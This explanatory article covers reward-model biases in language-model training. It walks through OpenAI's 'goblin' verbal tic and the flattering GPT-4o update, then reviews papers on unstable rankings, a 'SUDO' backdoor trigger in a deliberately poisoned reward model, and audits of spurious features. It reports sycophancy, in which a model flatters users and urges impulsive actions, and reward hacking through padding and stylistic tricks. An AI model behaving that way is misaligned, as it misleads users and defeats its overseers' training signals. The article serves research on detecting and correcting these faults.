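To build a reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training, people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Builders then fit the reward model R so that this formula, the Bradley–Terry model, predicts the choices as well as possible:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B))))

If A scores 2 points more than B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 88% of the time.

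The human choices used to train a reward model don't include reasons. Suppose careful answers tend to be longer, so that people prefer the longer answer in 70% of comparisons. A reward model that only counted words would then predict 70% of the choices correctly. A reward model that can partly detect care may still fit the choices better if it also rewards length, but it will then reward padding too.

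Length is only one such feature. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also measures paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words repeated from the question. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models in *One Bias After Another* and found that problems with length, overconfidence and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) persisted despite earlier work on them. They also found biases towards the styles of particular language models and the order of the answers.

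In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Builders usually limit how far the model can move from its starting point. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the ideal result of such training:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

A smaller β allows larger changes. Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain a certain word, the word adds 0.1 to the reward, and β is 0.05. Training then multiplies the odds of the word by e², or about 7.4, and its share rises to about 7%. If two answers are otherwise equal, the same 0.1 raises the predicted preference for the one containing the word from 50% to only 52.5%. A bias too small to notice in such comparisons can therefore still produce an obvious habit.

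### OpenAI's search for the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes a habit of this kind. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began to check for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming at the time, and a single "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless or even charming.

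Reviewers reading a random sample would probably have missed the change. If one answer in 10,000 had mentioned goblins before the launch, a sample of 500 answers after a 175% rise would contain only 0.14 mentions on average. In a million answers, the count would rise from 100 to 275, or by 17.5 standard deviations.

After GPT-5.4 came out, employees and users noticed a larger increase. This time OpenAI found that the words were concentrated under one of the personality settings, which let users choose ChatGPT's style. The "Nerdy" setting produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The word therefore appeared about 78 times as often per response under that setting as in all other responses.

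The setting's instructions partly explained this, because they told the model to be playful and to acknowledge the strangeness of the world. The counts could not show whether training had also contributed. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to score answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

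This comparison held the task constant, but the answers could differ in other ways. Those with goblins may also have been more playful, which the reward was meant to encourage. Replacing each goblin with a plainer image and scoring the answer again would have separated the two explanations, but OpenAI's account doesn't mention such a test. The 76.2% figure is also a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how many points a goblin added to an answer's score.

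OpenAI had applied this reward only under the Nerdy setting, but the habit also appeared without that setting. Researchers therefore tracked the rate of mentions during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions, and found that it rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. For example, if mentions had tripled from 9% to 27% of answers under the setting, they might have risen from 0.1% to 0.3% without it.

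Later training can reinforce such a habit. Builders often reuse a model's answers as fine-tuning examples, so a model can learn the habit directly from them and then write more examples that contain it. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

### What counts revealed and what needed inside access

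| Question | Evidence | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Has the habit grown? | Word counts before and after a release | Anyone with many answers from both versions |
| Where is it concentrated? | Word counts for each personality setting | Anyone who also knows the setting behind each answer |
| What encouraged it? | Reward scores for answers with and without the words | OpenAI |
| Did it spread beyond the setting during training? | Mentions over time, with and without the Nerdy instructions | OpenAI |
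| Could a later model learn it? | Creature words in the fine-tuning data | OpenAI |

A company that used the model in its own product could have noticed the rise and reported it, but it could not have traced the cause to a reward. It could have found the rise without suspecting goblins, by using software to compare the frequency of every word between two versions. Even with 50,000 words, chance would rarely shift any word's frequency by five standard deviations if the answers were independent. But a new version may use thousands of words more or less often for harmless reasons, and topics change with the news and the season. Someone would still have to read the list of changed words and recognise "goblin" as odd.

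### What each remedy achieved

OpenAI applied four remedies, and only the first has a clearly reported effect.

| Remedy | Effect |
|---|---|
| Retire the Nerdy setting in mid-March 2026 | Creature words became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking's answers |
| Remove the reward that favoured creature words | Takes away the incentive in later training, but doesn't change a finished model |
| Filter examples with creature words out of the training data | Makes the habit less likely in later models |
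| Tell GPT-5.5 in Codex to avoid creatures | Suppresses the words in that product but leaves the habit in the model |

GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had the Nerdy setting, where the habit had been most visible, but it still used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. Retiring the setting had not kept the habit out of the next model.

The Codex instruction was a stopgap. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces its wording, which bans mentioning goblins, pigeons and all other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". A programmer writing a game about goblins, for example, would need that exception. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the creature references.

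### A flattering update that passed its tests

A year earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o within days. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

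An invented example shows how this can happen without any fault in the primary reward. Suppose the primary reward gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary reward has 80% of the weight, the candid answer scores higher, at 0.90 to 0.66. If its weight falls to 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.78 to 0.70.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and so did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy and was researching related problems, but its release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong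 decision.

The A/B test was a poor check for this fault because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up ratings used in the new reward. If people reward flattery in the short term, training on their ratings encourages it, and the test then counts it as a success. OpenAI's initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had a working older model to return to, whereas the goblin habit had built up over several generations of models.

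OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates and their known limitations. Some of these measures depend on people noticing problems that nobody has listed. The search in the goblin case also began with complaints and a researcher's curiosity.

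### Rewording answers to find unstable scores

Builders can also test a reward model before they use it to train anything. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), released in May, looks for rankings that change when the wording changes but the meaning does not. The researchers began with pairs of answers that a reward model ranked correctly, and used three kinds of alteration to reverse the ranking:

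- **Paraphrase:** GPT-4o reworded the parts of both answers that most affected the scores, and repeated this until the ranking flipped.
- **Added phrases:** The better answer gained a warning that it might be harmful or misleading, and the worse one gained a sentence calling it helpful and safe.
- **Trigger word:** The prompt gained the word "SUDO", which reversed the rankings of a reward model trained on deliberately poisoned data.

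One example prompt was a question about when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed. With the added phrases, the reward model scored "July 4, 1776" higher than the correct answer, August 2.

The researchers then trained a small classifier to detect altered pairs from the reward model's internal activity. On a dataset about harmless answers, it detected paraphrased pairs with 92% to 95% accuracy using features from a sparse autoencoder, but only 51% to 56% using the raw activity. For pairs with added phrases, accuracy was 94% to 98% with the features and 69% to 79% with the raw activity. Sparse autoencoders did better here than in the studies where simple probes matched or beat them.

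However, GPT-4o had rewritten the paraphrased pairs but not the unaltered ones, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise GPT-4o's style. Paraphrases that left the ranking unchanged would have been a useful control. The classifier also learned from known alterations, although the paper reports that the advantage extended to new variants of them.

The paper tests two corrections that don't require retraining the reward model. One suppresses the features that the alterations activate most. The other uses all the features to learn an adjustment to the score, and is meant to leave the scores of unaltered answers unchanged. The table gives results for two reward models on the same dataset. "Restored" is the share of altered pairs that the correction ranked correctly, "kept" is the share of original pairs that stayed correct, and "general" is accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broader test.

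| Reward model and alteration | Suppression: restored | Kept | General | Adjustment: restored | Kept | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-based, paraphrase | 29.5% | 85.8% | 81.4% | 20.5% | 93.8% | 87.1% |
| Llama-based, added phrases | 25.2% | 83.9% | 81.3% | 81.3% | 96.1% | 86.4% |
| Qwen-based, paraphrase | 44.0% | 76.8% | 59.6% | 33.3% | 93.5% | 83.0% |
| Qwen-based, added phrases | 60.5% | 74.8% | 57.9% | 95.2% | 93.9% | 82.6% |

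Before correction, the general scores were 87.0% for the Llama-based model and 83.0% for the Qwen-based one. Suppression therefore seriously damaged the Qwen-based model, while the learned adjustment barely harmed it. But neither method restored half of the paraphrased pairs. Suppression worked much better against the trigger word, restoring 95.1% of pairs compared with 21.3% for the adjustment, probably because a single word activates a few features strongly.

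### Proposing reasons and testing them with edits

Rewording can show that a score is unstable without revealing which style the reward model favours. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to propose reasons in plain words and uses the reward model's scores to check them.

1. The reward model scores two answers to the same prompt.
2. The explainer proposes behaviours that might account for the difference, such as "breaks the solution into ordered steps".
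3. Another language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible.
4. The reward model scores both edited answers. A proposal succeeds if the first score rises and the second falls.
5. Further training makes the explainer more likely to produce successful proposals than unsuccessful ones.

He and colleagues tested the explainers on 300 new pairs of answers, with three proposals for each pair. For one reward model, 48.4% of the best explainer's proposals passed in both directions, compared with 32.3% before the training in step 5. The rate was 35.6% for GPT-4o and 21.1% for an older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes. Even after training, more than half of the proposals failed, so a builder should run the edits before acting on a proposal.

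The method examined 50 pairs scored by another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, and found six suspicious habits: padding, polished language, repeating the user's context, broadening the topic, assertive wording and precise statements of uncertainty. He and colleagues illustrate them with a question about a model's expected accuracy. The plain answer is "You can expect around 70% accuracy." The polished version, "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%", adds no information.

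They then used these habits to retrain three reward models. They kept the answer that people had preferred and added one of the habits to the rejected answer, so that the reward model would learn to prefer the better answer even when the other answer had the habit. For comparison, they retrained each model on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table shows accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to such superficial features.

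| Reward model | Before | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

The targeted data did best each time, but ordinary data alone produced well over half the gain. The targeted versions' scores on a test of general ability changed by between −1.3 and +1.7 points.

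The precise uncertainty statements show why someone has to judge each habit. In the example, the answer includes "roughly 80–90% confidence", although nothing in the question supports that figure. A well-founded figure would make the answer more useful, and a reward model should favour it.

### Auditing what people's preferences depend on

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, released in October, address this judgement directly. They collected 317 million judgements about 2.8 million texts, including upvotes for jokes and decisions to accept research papers, and trained models to predict them. In their definition, a feature is spurious if it is linked to the judgement through something other than the quality of the work, such as how the researchers collected the text or the context in which people saw it. Their audit has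 five stages:

1. Check that a proposed criterion measures something, by scoring examples with known answers.
2. Find out what it responds to. If it still predicts the judgement after software scrambles the word order, it probably reflects length or vocabulary and not argument or timing.
3. Hold a suspected feature constant. If a criterion no longer predicts the judgement among texts of the same length, length was doing the work.
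4. Change how the text was collected. The researchers transcribed broadcast and rejected comedy sketches with the same software, for example, to remove differences between human transcribers.
5. Decide whether the feature belongs to the quality of the work, and record the reasons. A language model makes this decision, and another settles disagreements.

To test the audit, the researchers added a footnote mark to 55% of popular jokes and 15% of unpopular ones. They then wrote two criteria that responded to the mark, and disguised one as a matter of craft, "typographic closure after the punchline". The audit caught both. Across all the jokes, the two criteria scored about 0.70 at ranking popular jokes above unpopular ones (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance), but they scored 0.50 among jokes that all had the mark or all lacked it. Scrambling the jokes did not expose the criteria, because it moved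 the mark away from the end of the joke, where the criteria required it to be.

The statistical stages did not wrongly flag any of the 112 genuine criteria. But they caught only 6 of 68 other criteria that the researchers had recorded as spurious, so catching the remaining 62 depended on the judgement in stage 5.

The researchers also estimated how much of their models' accuracy depended on spurious features by subtracting the part of each prediction that those features could explain. The table uses the same ranking score.

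| Task | Spurious features | Before | After | Share of the advantage over chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upvotes for stories | 70 | 0.792 | 0.737 | 19% |
| Upvotes for jokes | 58 | 0.747 | 0.641 | 43% |
| Citations of papers | 57 | 0.884 | 0.773 | 29% |
| Acceptance of papers | 43 | 0.777 | 0.654 | 44% |

These shares may be too high, because the subtraction also removes genuine quality that accompanies a spurious feature. For example, a longer story can also be a better one. The shares also depend on debatable decisions about which features are spurious. The audit counts fashionable technical vocabulary in papers as spurious, but a reviewer might consider it a sign that the work is timely.

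### Whether a preference for length is a fault

People disagree in the same way about length in reward models. A long answer may suit a request for a detailed explanation but not a request for a date. Spangher and colleagues conclude that whether length is part of what a community values is "a decision about the construct", meaning the quality the builder intends to measure.

Assuming that any effect of length on the reward is a fault can do harm. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with a reward that subtracted up to 8 points for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words). With the heaviest penalty, answers averaged 170 tokens, compared with 204 without a penalty. But accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, and the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Training without the penalty left both at their original levels, so the penalty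 caused the change. The penalized model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a multiple-choice test would not have revealed the damage.

This is probably because expressing doubt takes extra words. Sycophantic answers may also be shorter. In 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong, those that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter. A penalty on length could therefore favour agreement, although Lamparth and colleagues found no significant rise in sycophancy in their own experiment.

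An average can also hide an overcorrection. Lamparth and colleagues applied a published correction for length to five reward models, and the average strength of the correlation between length and reward across all prompts fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest models now tended to score shorter ones higher, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original one.

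They also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that has moved the problem elsewhere. A language model trained with the corrected reward will write different answers from those in the test set, and new biases may appear only in the model's answers. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough evidence to rule this out. They recommend using the corrected reward to train a language model, or to choose the best of several answers, and then measuring correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy in the results. A builder should repeat this with at least two different language models, because the same correction can help one and harm another.
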